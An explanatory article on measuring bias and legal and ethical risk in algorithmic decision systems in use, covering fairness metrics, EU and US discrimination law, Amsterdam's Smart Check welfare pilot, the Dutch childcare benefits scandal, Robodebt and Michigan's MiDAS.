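# Detecting legal and ethical risks in algorithmic systems while they are in use

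## What are bias, legal risk and ethical risk in a system that is already in use?

An algorithmic system is a model together with the data, thresholds, staff and procedures that turn the model's output into a decision. Lenders use such systems to grant or refuse loans, employers to sort job applicants, welfare offices to pick claims for inspection, and advertising platforms to choose who sees a housing advertisement. The provider is the body that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the body that uses it. A city that builds its own tool is in effect both.

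Computer scientists mostly use "bias" to mean a difference in how a system treats groups or individuals, which they measure with a fairness metric. A legal risk is the chance that running the system breaks the law, most often a ban on discrimination by a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. An ethical risk is the chance that the system wrongs someone, whether or not the law forbids it. Developers often try to "debias" a model before launch by changing its data, training or output to improve a chosen fairness metric. Whether this prevents unlawful or wrongful results depends a good deal on what happens between the model's output and its effect on a person.

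### One application, from form to consequence

Suppose a woman applies for income support in a European city that screens claims with a model, as Amsterdam tried to do. She fills in a form, and the welfare office adds its existing records on her household and past benefits. From these data, the model calculates a score between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that her claim contains a serious error. If the score is below a threshold set by the office, say 0.6, the office processes her claim as usual. If it is higher, the software flags the claim, and a caseworker opens an investigation, asks for bank statements, and then clears, corrects or rejects the claim. Her money may arrive on time, six weeks late or not at all.

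Harm can enter at each of these points. The training examples are old investigations, so they record whom earlier caseworkers chose to investigate as well as who had made errors. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) describes this as measurement bias, where the recorded label measures the real thing incompletely and the model will probably reproduce the gap if it correlates with a sensitive trait. Somebody also chose to predict "serious error" rather than "needs help with the form". The threshold sets how many blameless claimants the office is willing to bother, and a manager can move it without changing the model. A caseworker may treat a flag as a reason to investigate or as a finding of guilt.

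Researchers have not studied these points equally. Black, Naidu and colleagues surveyed the field in a 2023 paper reprinted in Black and Stoyanovich's *Responsibility in the Data Science Lifecycle*. They found that most research focused on the statistical modelling stage, and comparatively little on how people formulate the problem or on deployment and monitoring.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal followed a similar sequence. In January 2021 the Dutch government resigned because its Tax and Customs Administration had falsely accused parents of fraud. The administration's risk model included Dutch citizenship as a factor. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, whose findings Weerts and colleagues analyse, this could raise the scores of applicants without Dutch nationality, and a higher score made manual scrutiny by an employee more likely. The authority considered the extra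 scrutiny a disadvantage in itself, even before any accusation. The wrongful accusations continued for a decade, and parents who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. The scandal also involved the administration's whole working procedure, so examining the model alone would have missed much of it.

### Four ways to count errors

To measure fairness, we need to know whether the system flagged each claim and whether the claim contained a serious error. A confusion matrix counts the claims in each of the four possible combinations. Here are invented figures for 100 claimants in each of two groups.

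| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Flag, serious error (true positive, TP) | 15 | 30 |
| Flag, correct claim (false positive, FP) | 8 | 6 |
| No flag, serious error (false negative, FN) | 5 | 10 |
| No flag, correct claim (true negative, TN) | 72 | 54 |

The base rate, the share of a group that actually has the outcome, is 20% in group A and 40% in group B. Four common metrics have the following values.

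| Metric | What it compares | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity (also demographic parity) | share with a flag: (TP + FP) / everyone | 23% | 36% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 10% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 35% | 17% |
| Equalized odds | false positive rate, and false negative rate FN / (FN + TP) | 10% and 25% | 10% and 25% |

This system satisfies equalized odds exactly but misses statistical parity by 13 percentage points. Whether it is fair depends on which outcomes are compared. A blameless claimant has the same 10% chance of being investigated in either group. But a flag on a group A claim is wrong about twice as often as a flag on a group B claim, which matters to a caseworker deciding how hard to press. Group B as a whole is also investigated far more often.

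As long as the base rates differ, no cleverer model could make all of these gaps vanish at once, short of one that flagged nobody. Write p for the base rate, FPR for the false positive rate and TPR for the true positive rate (the share of real errors that the system flags, here 75%). Then:

- share with a flag = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR
- false discovery rate = (1 − p) × FPR / [p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR]

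If two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, the share of claims flagged must differ between them, unless TPR equals FPR, in which case the system flags correct and faulty claims equally often. The false discovery rate must also differ, unless TPR or FPR is zero. Choosing a metric therefore means taking a position. As Weerts and colleagues point out, someone who demands demographic parity does not accept the recorded truth as a justification for a gap, perhaps because the records are themselves biased, while someone who settles for equalized odds accepts the recorded truth and with it the status quo.

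The same formulas show why a metric can change even when the model does not. Distribution shift is a difference between the cases a model was built on and the cases it is used on. Suppose the city simplifies its form and group B's base rate drops from 40% to 20%, with TPR and FPR unchanged. Group B's column then becomes identical to group A's, so the statistical parity gap closes. This looks like progress, but the false discovery rate for group B doubles from 17% to 35%. Real shifts are usually messier because the error rates change too. A deployer may use the model on a different population from the one in the training data, or the population itself may change over the years, which engineers call concept drift.

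### Three places to remove bias

Methods of bias removal fall into three families, according to where engineers intervene.

Pre-processing changes the training data before training starts. Engineers may relabel some examples or give them different weights. For example, the reweighing method in the software toolkit *AI Fairness 360* (2018) assigns a weight to each combination of group and label.

In-processing methods change how a model is trained. Engineers can add a penalty that grows as the model departs from a fairness constraint. They can instead train a second, adversarial model to infer the sensitive trait from the first model's predictions, an example given in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025).

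Post-processing changes a model's output without changing the model. In the welfare example, the office could raise group B's threshold until the system flagged 23 of the group's claims instead of 36. That would produce statistical parity but, on these figures, violate equalized odds.

The choice of bias mitigation method often depends on how much access someone has to the model. According to *AI Fairness 360*, someone who can treat the model only as a black box can use only post-processing, which changes the model's output. Many deployers who buy a finished product are in this position. Research has mostly focused on other methods. Of the 341 publications in the survey *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), 212 change the training, 123 change the data and only 56 change the output, with some publications counted in more than one group.

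### What discrimination law forbids

EU law has two concepts of discrimination, direct and indirect. Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. It does not require bad intent, and it can be justified only under a few listed exceptions. It also includes treatment based on a close enough proxy for the characteristic. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has held that refusing to hire someone because of pregnancy is direct sex discrimination.

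Indirect discrimination occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), the Race Equality Directive, uses this definition, as do related directives. A Greek police rule requiring applicants to be at least 1.70 metres tall fell under this definition because it excluded far more women than men.

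The Court of Justice of the European Union has never set a number for how large the disadvantage must be. Weerts and colleagues cite a case in which 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women could meet a condition, and the court did not find the women's share considerably smaller. The court examines justification more closely. In December 2025 it ruled on a Danish law that cuts public family housing in certain areas. According to the court's *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), one criterion for these areas is that more than half the residents are "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". Courthouse News reported that Denmark's good intentions will not be enough, and that the state has to show with concrete evidence that the measures are strictly necessary and that nothing less disruptive would work.

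The childcare case shows that the boundary between direct and indirect discrimination can be unclear. Nationality was an explicit input, which looks like direct discrimination, but the Dutch authority analysed it as indirect. It reasoned that the administration could have used a less discriminatory factor that combined nationality with lawful residence.

American law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. The Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025) defines disparate treatment as intentional harm based on race, sex or another forbidden motive. Disparate impact is disproportionate and unjustified harm to a group from a seemingly neutral policy, regardless of intent. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) warns that these are not equivalent to the European concepts of direct and indirect discrimination. The clearest difference is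 that a European deployer can discriminate directly without meaning to.

Courts decide disparate-impact claims in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that a specific practice causes a substantial disparity. The defendant must then show that the practice is justified, which for an employer means that it is job related and consistent with business necessity. The plaintiff can still win by pointing to a less discriminatory practice that would serve the same need. To judge the size of the disparity, federal employment regulators have generally looked for a selection rate below 80% of the most selected group's rate. The result can depend on which outcome counts as selection. In the welfare table, if "selected" means that a claim passes without a flag, group B's rate is 64/77, or 83%, of group A's, and the system passes the 80% test. If it means that a claim is flagged, the same decisions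 give a ratio of 23/36, or 64%, and the system fails.

Much of this is now disputed at the federal level. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers public programmes that take federal money, but private plaintiffs already could not bring disparate impact suits under it. The Department of Justice (2025) then removed disparate impact from its own Title VI regulations, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) did the same. In credit, the consumer finance regulator's new rule eliminated the effects test from July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Two civil society groups have sued over that rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

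Justice Department lawyers concluded in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the regulators' employment guidelines are unconstitutional and that the doctrine should reach only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to withdrawing the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Neither the opinion nor a withdrawal would repeal Title VII, the employment statute into which Congress wrote the three-step test in 1991. Many state laws also keep the doctrine, according to Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations*.

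### Breaking a rule and wronging a person

The American credit rule shows that legal risk can fall while ethical risk stays the same. A lender whose model turns away far more women than men for no good business reason faced less federal legal risk from July 21, 2026, but the women it turned away after that date were no better off.

A similar gap exists in Europe. A screening model might send investigators mostly to poor households. Many people would call that wrong, but the EU's equality directives do not cover income or socio-economic background. Conversely, an office that fails to keep a legally required record breaks the law even if every claimant got the right decision.

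In *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, Hasan, Brown and colleagues describe a method for assessing ethical risk, drawn from four years of assessing clients' systems. They first list everyone whose rights or interests the system could affect and every harm they can think of, then rank the harms by likelihood times magnitude. They then do the same for the closest alternative without AI. This comparison matters because caseworkers who choose files on a hunch also produce false positives, though nobody may ever have measured the rate.

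### Test, audit and runtime monitor

A test before launch runs the model on past cases whose answers the developers already know, so they can fill in all four cells of the confusion matrix. Hasan and colleagues want test data to mimic the conditions of use as far as possible, to include self-identified race and gender, and to cover enough people in each group that matters. But even data that meets these standards cannot include future applicants or reflect a manager's later changes to the threshold.

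An audit examines a system at a point in time. The examiner may be the owner or an outsider, though Hasan and colleagues reserve the word for independent examinations and call in-house work an assessment. An audit can cover files, contracts and staff interviews as well as the model, but it takes time. In 2020 the American lender Upstart agreed to let a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, investigate racial disparities in its lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant gap between Black and white applicants, then tried many combinations of input features to look for a less discriminatory model. They found one, but it was somewhat less accurate. Black, Naidu and colleagues report that Upstart had already updated the model under investigation by then.

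A runtime monitor is software that reads a running system's inputs, decisions and outcomes and reports whether a stated property holds. The EU AI Act will require some providers to collect this kind of evidence after release. The monitor evaluates the system on its real applicants and at the threshold in force, and it can raise an alarm within days of a change.

The welfare office lacks the full confusion matrix. It can calculate the share of claims flagged in each group at once, provided someone has recorded who belongs to which group. It can calculate the false discovery rate some weeks later, when caseworkers close their investigations. It may never be able to calculate the false positive rate or check equalized odds, because both depend on knowing which of the uninvestigated claims were correct. To find out, the office would have to investigate a random sample of people whom the system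 had not flagged.

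## Does a model that was debiased before launch stay fair in use?

In 2023, Amsterdam tried a debiased welfare screening model, Smart Check, on real applicants. The city had found and corrected a bias in the model before launch, but a different bias appeared once it went live. Outsiders know an unusual amount about this case because Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit investigative newsroom, obtained the model and its code and arranged for the city to run further tests on the real outcomes.

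### How the city built Smart Check

Amsterdam began the project in 2019. At the time, a caseworker read each application for benefits and sent suspicious ones to the enforcement department, whose investigators could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. According to city figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), investigators found no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, reject a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its own caseworkers. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the main aim as keeping people out of debt, since applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess.

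Smart Check is an explainable boosting machine, a model that learns a separate curve for each feature, adds up the contributions and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. A caseworker can therefore see how much each feature, such as an applicant's assets, added to the score. The city used 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to leave out stand-ins for them such as postal codes. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the tool, one employee then checked whether the flag made sense, a second investigated, and a third made the decision.

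The training data were 3,400 past investigations, all of people caseworkers had already suspected. More than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while in practice caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to interpretation.

The city chose the false positive share as its fairness metric. This is the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the group's size. The city reasoned that a needless investigation is the harm that matters, and that groups should bear this burden equally. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that a measure of efficiency. The false positive share is also practical, because an office can calculate it from the results of its investigations and the size of each group, without knowing anything about the claims it never investigated.

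But the metric does not adjust for how many people in each group made no error. In the notation of the previous section, the false positive share equals (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have equal shares but different base rates, people who made no error are more likely to be wrongly flagged in the group with the higher base rate.

To test the first model, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Lighthouse Reports published these figures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last two rows are calculated from the others.

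| First model | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a flag | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Base rate (p) | about 60% | about 47% |
| True positive rate | about 59% | about 44% |

On three of the four published metrics, non-Dutch applicants come off worse. On the false discovery rate, Dutch applicants do.

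The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing them. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, as they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

### What reweighting did

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they removed the bias, so they reweighted the training data. In the standard version of this method, each combination of group and label gets the weight

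(share of the group × share of the label) / share of the combination.

If two groups of equal size have the base rates in the table, 53.5% of all cases are positive. A positive case from the first group gets a weight of 0.535/0.60, or 0.89, and a positive case from the second gets 0.535/0.47, or 1.14. Negative cases get 1.16 and 0.88, respectively. With these weights, both groups have a base rate of 53.5% in training, so inferring a case's group no longer improves the model's predictions there. Amsterdam applied weights in this direction to applicants with non-Western and Western nationalities.

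After debiasing, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share on the city's test data, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The model still treated men worse than women, a gap the city had not tried to correct. It had also been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and reweighting widened that gap. The city later said that its bias analysis had not covered whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that a model corrected for migration background as a whole could still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in particular postal codes, without anyone easily noticing.

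Reweighting also moves errors between the groups it is supposed to equalise. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied this on simulated patients whose true condition they knew. In each of 3,000 runs they generated 10,000 people in two groups, which had different disease rates in most conditions, and trained six types of model with and without reweighting. Reweighting narrowed the gap in missed cases between the groups, as intended. But when the group with the higher disease rate was a minority, the share of its sick members that logistic regression missed rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, and about three-quarters of the narrowing came from this increase. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed that the model had become worse for this group.

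In a logistic regression that includes group membership, reweighting shifts each group's predicted log-odds by a fixed amount, from the group's own base rate towards the overall one. Scores fall in the group with the higher base rate and rise in the other. In medicine, this harms the patients whose scores fall, because the model misses more of their illnesses. In welfare screening, being flagged is the burden, so the people whose scores rise are worse off. In Amsterdam, those would be Western and Dutch applicants.

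### What the impossibility results prove

The gap in false positives shrank, but Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. The newsroom calls this trade-off "mathematically guaranteed" and says that, as long as base rates differ, any attempt to reduce bias on the false positive rate must worsen it on the false discovery rate, statistical parity or both. The theorems it has in mind do not prove a claim this broad.

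They rest on one identity, which follows from the earlier formula for the false discovery rate (FDR). The number of wrong flags per right flag is

FDR/(1 − FDR) = (1 − p) × FPR / (p × TPR),

and after rearranging,

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × TPR.

Amsterdam's published false positive rates, 43.88% for non-Dutch applicants and 25.86% for Dutch ones, fit the equation. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of applicants without an error, which is 17.68/43.88 or 40.3% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.70/25.86 or 53.0% for Dutch ones, so p is 0.597 and 0.470. The true positive rates are then 0.592 and 0.444. The right-hand side is 1.482 × 0.500 × 0.592 = 0.439 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.888 × 0.656 × 0.444 = 0.259 for Dutch ones.

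In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) used this identity to settle part of a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had shown that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Its developer replied that a high-risk rating was right equally often for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the data, from Broward County in Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If p differs between groups and FDR is the same, then FPR and TPR cannot both be the same, apart from degenerate cases such as a tool that never wrongly flags anyone.

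Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores rather than yes-or-no flags. They consider three conditions:

- calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of, say, 0.3, 30% truly have the outcome
- balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups
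- balance for the negative class: people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups

All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the two groups have equal base rates. A second theorem shows that a score can almost meet the three conditions only if the data almost fit one of those two cases. The results apply to any method of scoring, including a caseworker's judgment.

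But neither proof rules out improving a biased model on several metrics at once, and Amsterdam's own figures give a counterexample to the stronger claim. Suppose the office discarded a random quarter of the first model's flags on non-Dutch applicants. The share of non-Dutch applicants flagged would fall from 53.0% to 39.8%, much closer to the Dutch 34.6%. The non-Dutch false positive rate would fall from 43.9% to 32.9%, compared with 25.9% for Dutch applicants, and the non-Dutch false positive share would fall from 17.7% to 13.3%, compared with 13.7%. The two groups' true positive rates would become equal, at 44%. The non-Dutch false discovery rate would stay at 33.3%, because a random draw removes right and wrong flags in the same proportion. Of the four gaps in the published figures, three would shrink and the fourth would not change.

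No welfare office should work this way, since it lets errors through and treats people differently by nationality. But it means that the wider gap in Smart Check's false discovery rates resulted from this particular correction. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were already right more often than flags on Dutch applicants, and a method that requires stronger evidence before flagging these non-Dutch applicants tends to make the remaining flags even more reliable.

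### The pilot

From June to August 2023, Smart Check screened all incoming applications, and its flags now had consequences. The city's pages give an April start, probably because they count an earlier phase in which staff reviewed the same files alongside the model. The model screened nearly 1,600 applications during the pilot.

Once the model was in use, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. The city had promised in its public register to watch the model's fairness closely during the pilot, and a statistical monitor might have detected the change while applications were still coming in.

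Accounts of the model's performance conflict. According to Lighthouse Reports, the pilot mostly led to more investigations, which were about as likely to find something as those under the caseworkers' process. openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The two accounts cannot both be true if they use the same baseline, because more investigations with the same success rate mean more false positives. The city also could no longer compare the model and the caseworkers on the same applications once the model had fully replaced their first screening.

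The city's evaluation did not establish whether the model discriminated. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" rule out discrimination, and he and others wanted about 12 more months of testing. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot in late November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to the fall of 2024, but every other account, including the newsroom's methodology, gives November 2023.) The city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected.

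### Why the bias may have reversed

The reweighted model had nearly equal false positive shares on the earlier data but unequal ones in the pilot. If the city did not change the model or the threshold in between, the difference must come from the applicants, the people judging them, or chance.

A change in base rates is the obvious possible cause, because the training cases were so unlike ordinary applicants. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, analyzed the case where only the base rates change and the model's inputs for people with a given outcome in a given group keep the same distribution. The true and false positive rates then stay the same, so a model that satisfied equalized odds still does. The false positive share can change because it depends on p.

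A fall in base rates alone, though, would have moved the bias in the opposite direction from the one Amsterdam saw. If the reweighted model had equal false positive shares on data with the base rates in the table, its false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants must have been 0.530/0.403, or 1.3 times, the Dutch rate. If both base rates then fell to a few percent, nearly all applicants would be blameless, so the false positive share would approach the false positive rate and the model would wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants about 1.3 times as often as Dutch applicants. Base rates alone could have produced the reversal only if at least 24% of non-Dutch applications warranted investigation, which seems unlikely because the city's caseworkers flagged around 7%. Some broader change in who applied, or in what their files looked like, remains possible.

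The threshold explains a different failure, the excess of flags. If half the training cases and 7% of real applicants were positive, and nothing else differed, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%, so the model would flag far too many people. This fits the pilot data, in which Lighthouse Reports found that false positives had grown greatly relative to false negatives. However, missed errors would also have been harder to discover once caseworkers stopped screening every file. The newsroom thinks a higher threshold could easily have fixed the excess of flags, but that the reversed bias is harder to explain. A different threshold could also have changed the gap between groups, but working out how would require each applicant's score, and the newsroom had only totals.

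Subjective labels are harder to rule out. A false positive is a flag that an investigator later judged unnecessary, so it depends on the investigator as well as the applicant. The experts' verdicts had consequences in the pilot but not in the earlier test. The pilot's bias, against women and Dutch nationals, was also in the same direction as the bias the city had measured in its caseworkers' process. Perhaps investigators cleared these groups more readily, whether the model or a caseworker had flagged the file. The published totals cannot confirm this, and a second investigator would have to judge a sample of the same files without seeing the first verdict or the applicant's nationality.

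The correction may also have overshot. Its size was based on the gap between groups in the training data, and it stayed in the model during the pilot whether or not that gap still existed. Ionescu and colleagues saw reweighting overshoot in one of their six model types, a decision tree. Before reweighting, the gap in missed cases between the majority and the minority group with the higher disease rate was only 0.3 percentage points. Afterward, it was 4.3 points in the opposite direction. In their simulations, the models had data on each person's group. Smart Check did not, so any correction had to work through features that correlate with nationality, which made its effect harder to predict. Scoring the pilot applications with both the original and the reweighted model would test this explanation. If the original model also disadvantaged Dutch applicants, reweighting would not be the cause.

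The pilot's gap between men and women could also be due to chance. If the pilot had covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, the relative difference would be 22%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points, so the model might have had no sex bias. With rates of 20% and 24.4%, the same relative difference, the interval would be 0.3 to 8.5 points, which just excludes zero. These rates are invented, but anyone with the pilot's actual counts can do the same calculation. The analysis also covered eight demographic splits, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a gap by chance.

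To isolate this kind of uncertainty, *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) keeps the models fixed, audits them repeatedly on fresh samples, and sorts the verdicts into correct, incorrect and inconclusive. In some cases, a procedure that reached firm conclusions more often also made more mistakes. Amsterdam's "inconclusive" may have been the right conclusion to draw from 1,600 applications.

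Base rates are therefore unlikely to be the only cause, and the threshold appears to be one reason for the excess of flags. The counts are enough to test for chance, but the available data cannot distinguish a change in the applicants from a change in how investigators judged them.

The data also have weaknesses. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had adjusted the numbers, and the results largely agree with the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its split between training and test data. Its new figures for the reweighted model also differ from those in its earlier bias report by more than rounding can explain, although they lead to the same conclusions.

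### Do fairness gains usually survive?

The Amsterdam evidence covers one model in one city over a few months. Theory gives some reason to expect the same problem elsewhere, depending on the metric. Asiaee and Aryan proved that a fixed model with statistical parity loses it when the groups' base rates change, unless the model is uninformative or the two base rates change in one particular proportion. Equalized odds is less vulnerable to such changes, but only under their assumption that the pattern of inputs for people with the same outcome stays the same. That assumption is plausible for the symptoms of a disease but much less so for a label like "investigation worthy", which can change when an office redesigns a form or trains its staff differently.

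The longest record is in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, which tracked, over 10 years, models that predict complications after surgery. The model for hospital readmission became less accurate overall, but its racial gaps stayed stable because it deteriorated similarly for everyone. In the pneumonia model, the predicted risks drifted away from the actual ones more for men than for women. This made the model's performance for the two sexes more alike, so a hospital that tracked only the gap would have recorded an improvement in fairness even though the predictions for men got worse.

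In lending, *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025) tested an unchanged model on data from several years. The racial gap in statistical parity varied between roughly 1 and 3 percentage points, and the gap in true positive rates between 1 and 8. The swings were largest in the 2020 and 2021 test years, for which the researchers simulated a recession and in which employment data had more influence on the predictions. Recalibrating the model for each group reduced the average parity gap by about 2.6 points without making the model worse at ranking borrowers. Because the recession was artificial, these figures are weak evidence of how far a real lender's gaps would move, but they suggest that repeated correction can help when the effect of a single correction fades.

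Engineers can also try to protect a model's fairness before launch. The training method Shifty, for example, searches for a model that will stay fair when the mix of groups changes, and returns no model if it cannot find one. In the experiments in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026), Shifty returned no model in as many as 5 of 10 runs at a given setting.

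## Can a system with no measurable bias still break the law or wrong people?

Even if a correction lasted and the gap between groups stayed at zero for as long as the system ran, the people it affected could still have good grounds for complaint. A fairness metric compares groups, so it does not detect mistakes that affect all groups equally. It also does not test whether the model is predicting the right thing. Courts decide discrimination cases partly on questions of justification that no ratio can settle, and many of a deployer's other legal duties have nothing to do with groups.

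### Systems that were wrong for everyone

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, now known as Robodebt, to reclaim benefits it believed it had overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. The system therefore divided a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with what she had reported for each one. If the average was higher, the government presumed she had under-reported her income and asked her to prove otherwise. If she did not, the government demanded money back.

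A student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and live on benefits for the other half. Her annual income would be A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. She would then appear to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights for which she truthfully reported no income. If benefits fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200 a fortnight (an invented rule, simpler than the real one), she would face a debt of 13 × A$400, or A$5,200, when she owed nothing.

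The government eventually admitted that it had no proper legal basis for debts calculated this way. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The judge thought it should have been obvious to ministers and senior officials that many people on benefits do not earn a steady income.

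A debt that rested on averaging alone was invalid whether or not the rate of false debts differed between groups. If men and women had equally irregular earnings, averaging would have produced false debts at the same rate for both, and a fairness metric would have shown no gap. Engineers could also have equalised the rates artificially, but this would not have made the debts valid.

An outside examination also missed the problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes advice from 2014 that averaging might not comply with social security law, but the proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 did not mention averaging. A senior official intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2017 investigation, and the Ombudsman concluded that the system complied with the law. The system ran for another two and a half years. The commission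 found that this official and one other had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, and cleared the other four people it investigated.

A Royal Commission had already called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. In June 2026, a judge approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 claimants. That took the programme's cost to the government above A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

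In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency launched the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find benefit fraud, which requires intent, but the software had no programming for judging intent. The agency punished people based on its findings. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, MiDAS compared employers' wage records with claims and sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire when the two did not match. A claimant who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did a claimant who chose certain answers, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

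Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, had stopped collecting benefits in 2013 and did not answer a questionnaire that the agency posted to her online account in 2014. The agency charged her $7,095 for benefits, plus a fourfold penalty of $28,380. She admitted that she had periodically deleted the agency's emails, but failing to read them is poor evidence of fraud.

The state later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. According to the Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator. The Associated Press (2017) reported that an earlier review had put the computer's error rate at 93%. That smaller review covered 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced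 state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

The investigators may have handled different kinds of cases, so the two reversal rates do not measure how much human review helped. Staff who decided fraud cases had to use the same decision rules as the software. Consultants had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed, but they had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination".

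Most of the reversals involved people who had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. MiDAS may therefore have been reasonably good at finding overpayments while being mostly wrong about fraud. An auditor who used overpayment as the true outcome could have found low and equal error rates for every group. Complaints would not have revealed the scale of the problem either, because only 4,955 fraud cases from the period, about 7% of the combined total, went through the appeals process.

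The agency switched off automated fraud decisions in August 2015. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the decisions had violated federal regulations, according to a later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Whether the forms also violated the constitutional right to due process remains open. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit gave two supervisors immunity without deciding that question, partly because the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The state settled a separate class action for $20 million, and the settlement received final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). It covered about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's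 Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).

A tool with no predictive value can satisfy some fairness metrics perfectly. Imagine a hiring system that rejects applicants at random, each with probability q, whatever their applications contain. Its rejection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate are all q in every group, so it satisfies both statistical parity and equalized odds.

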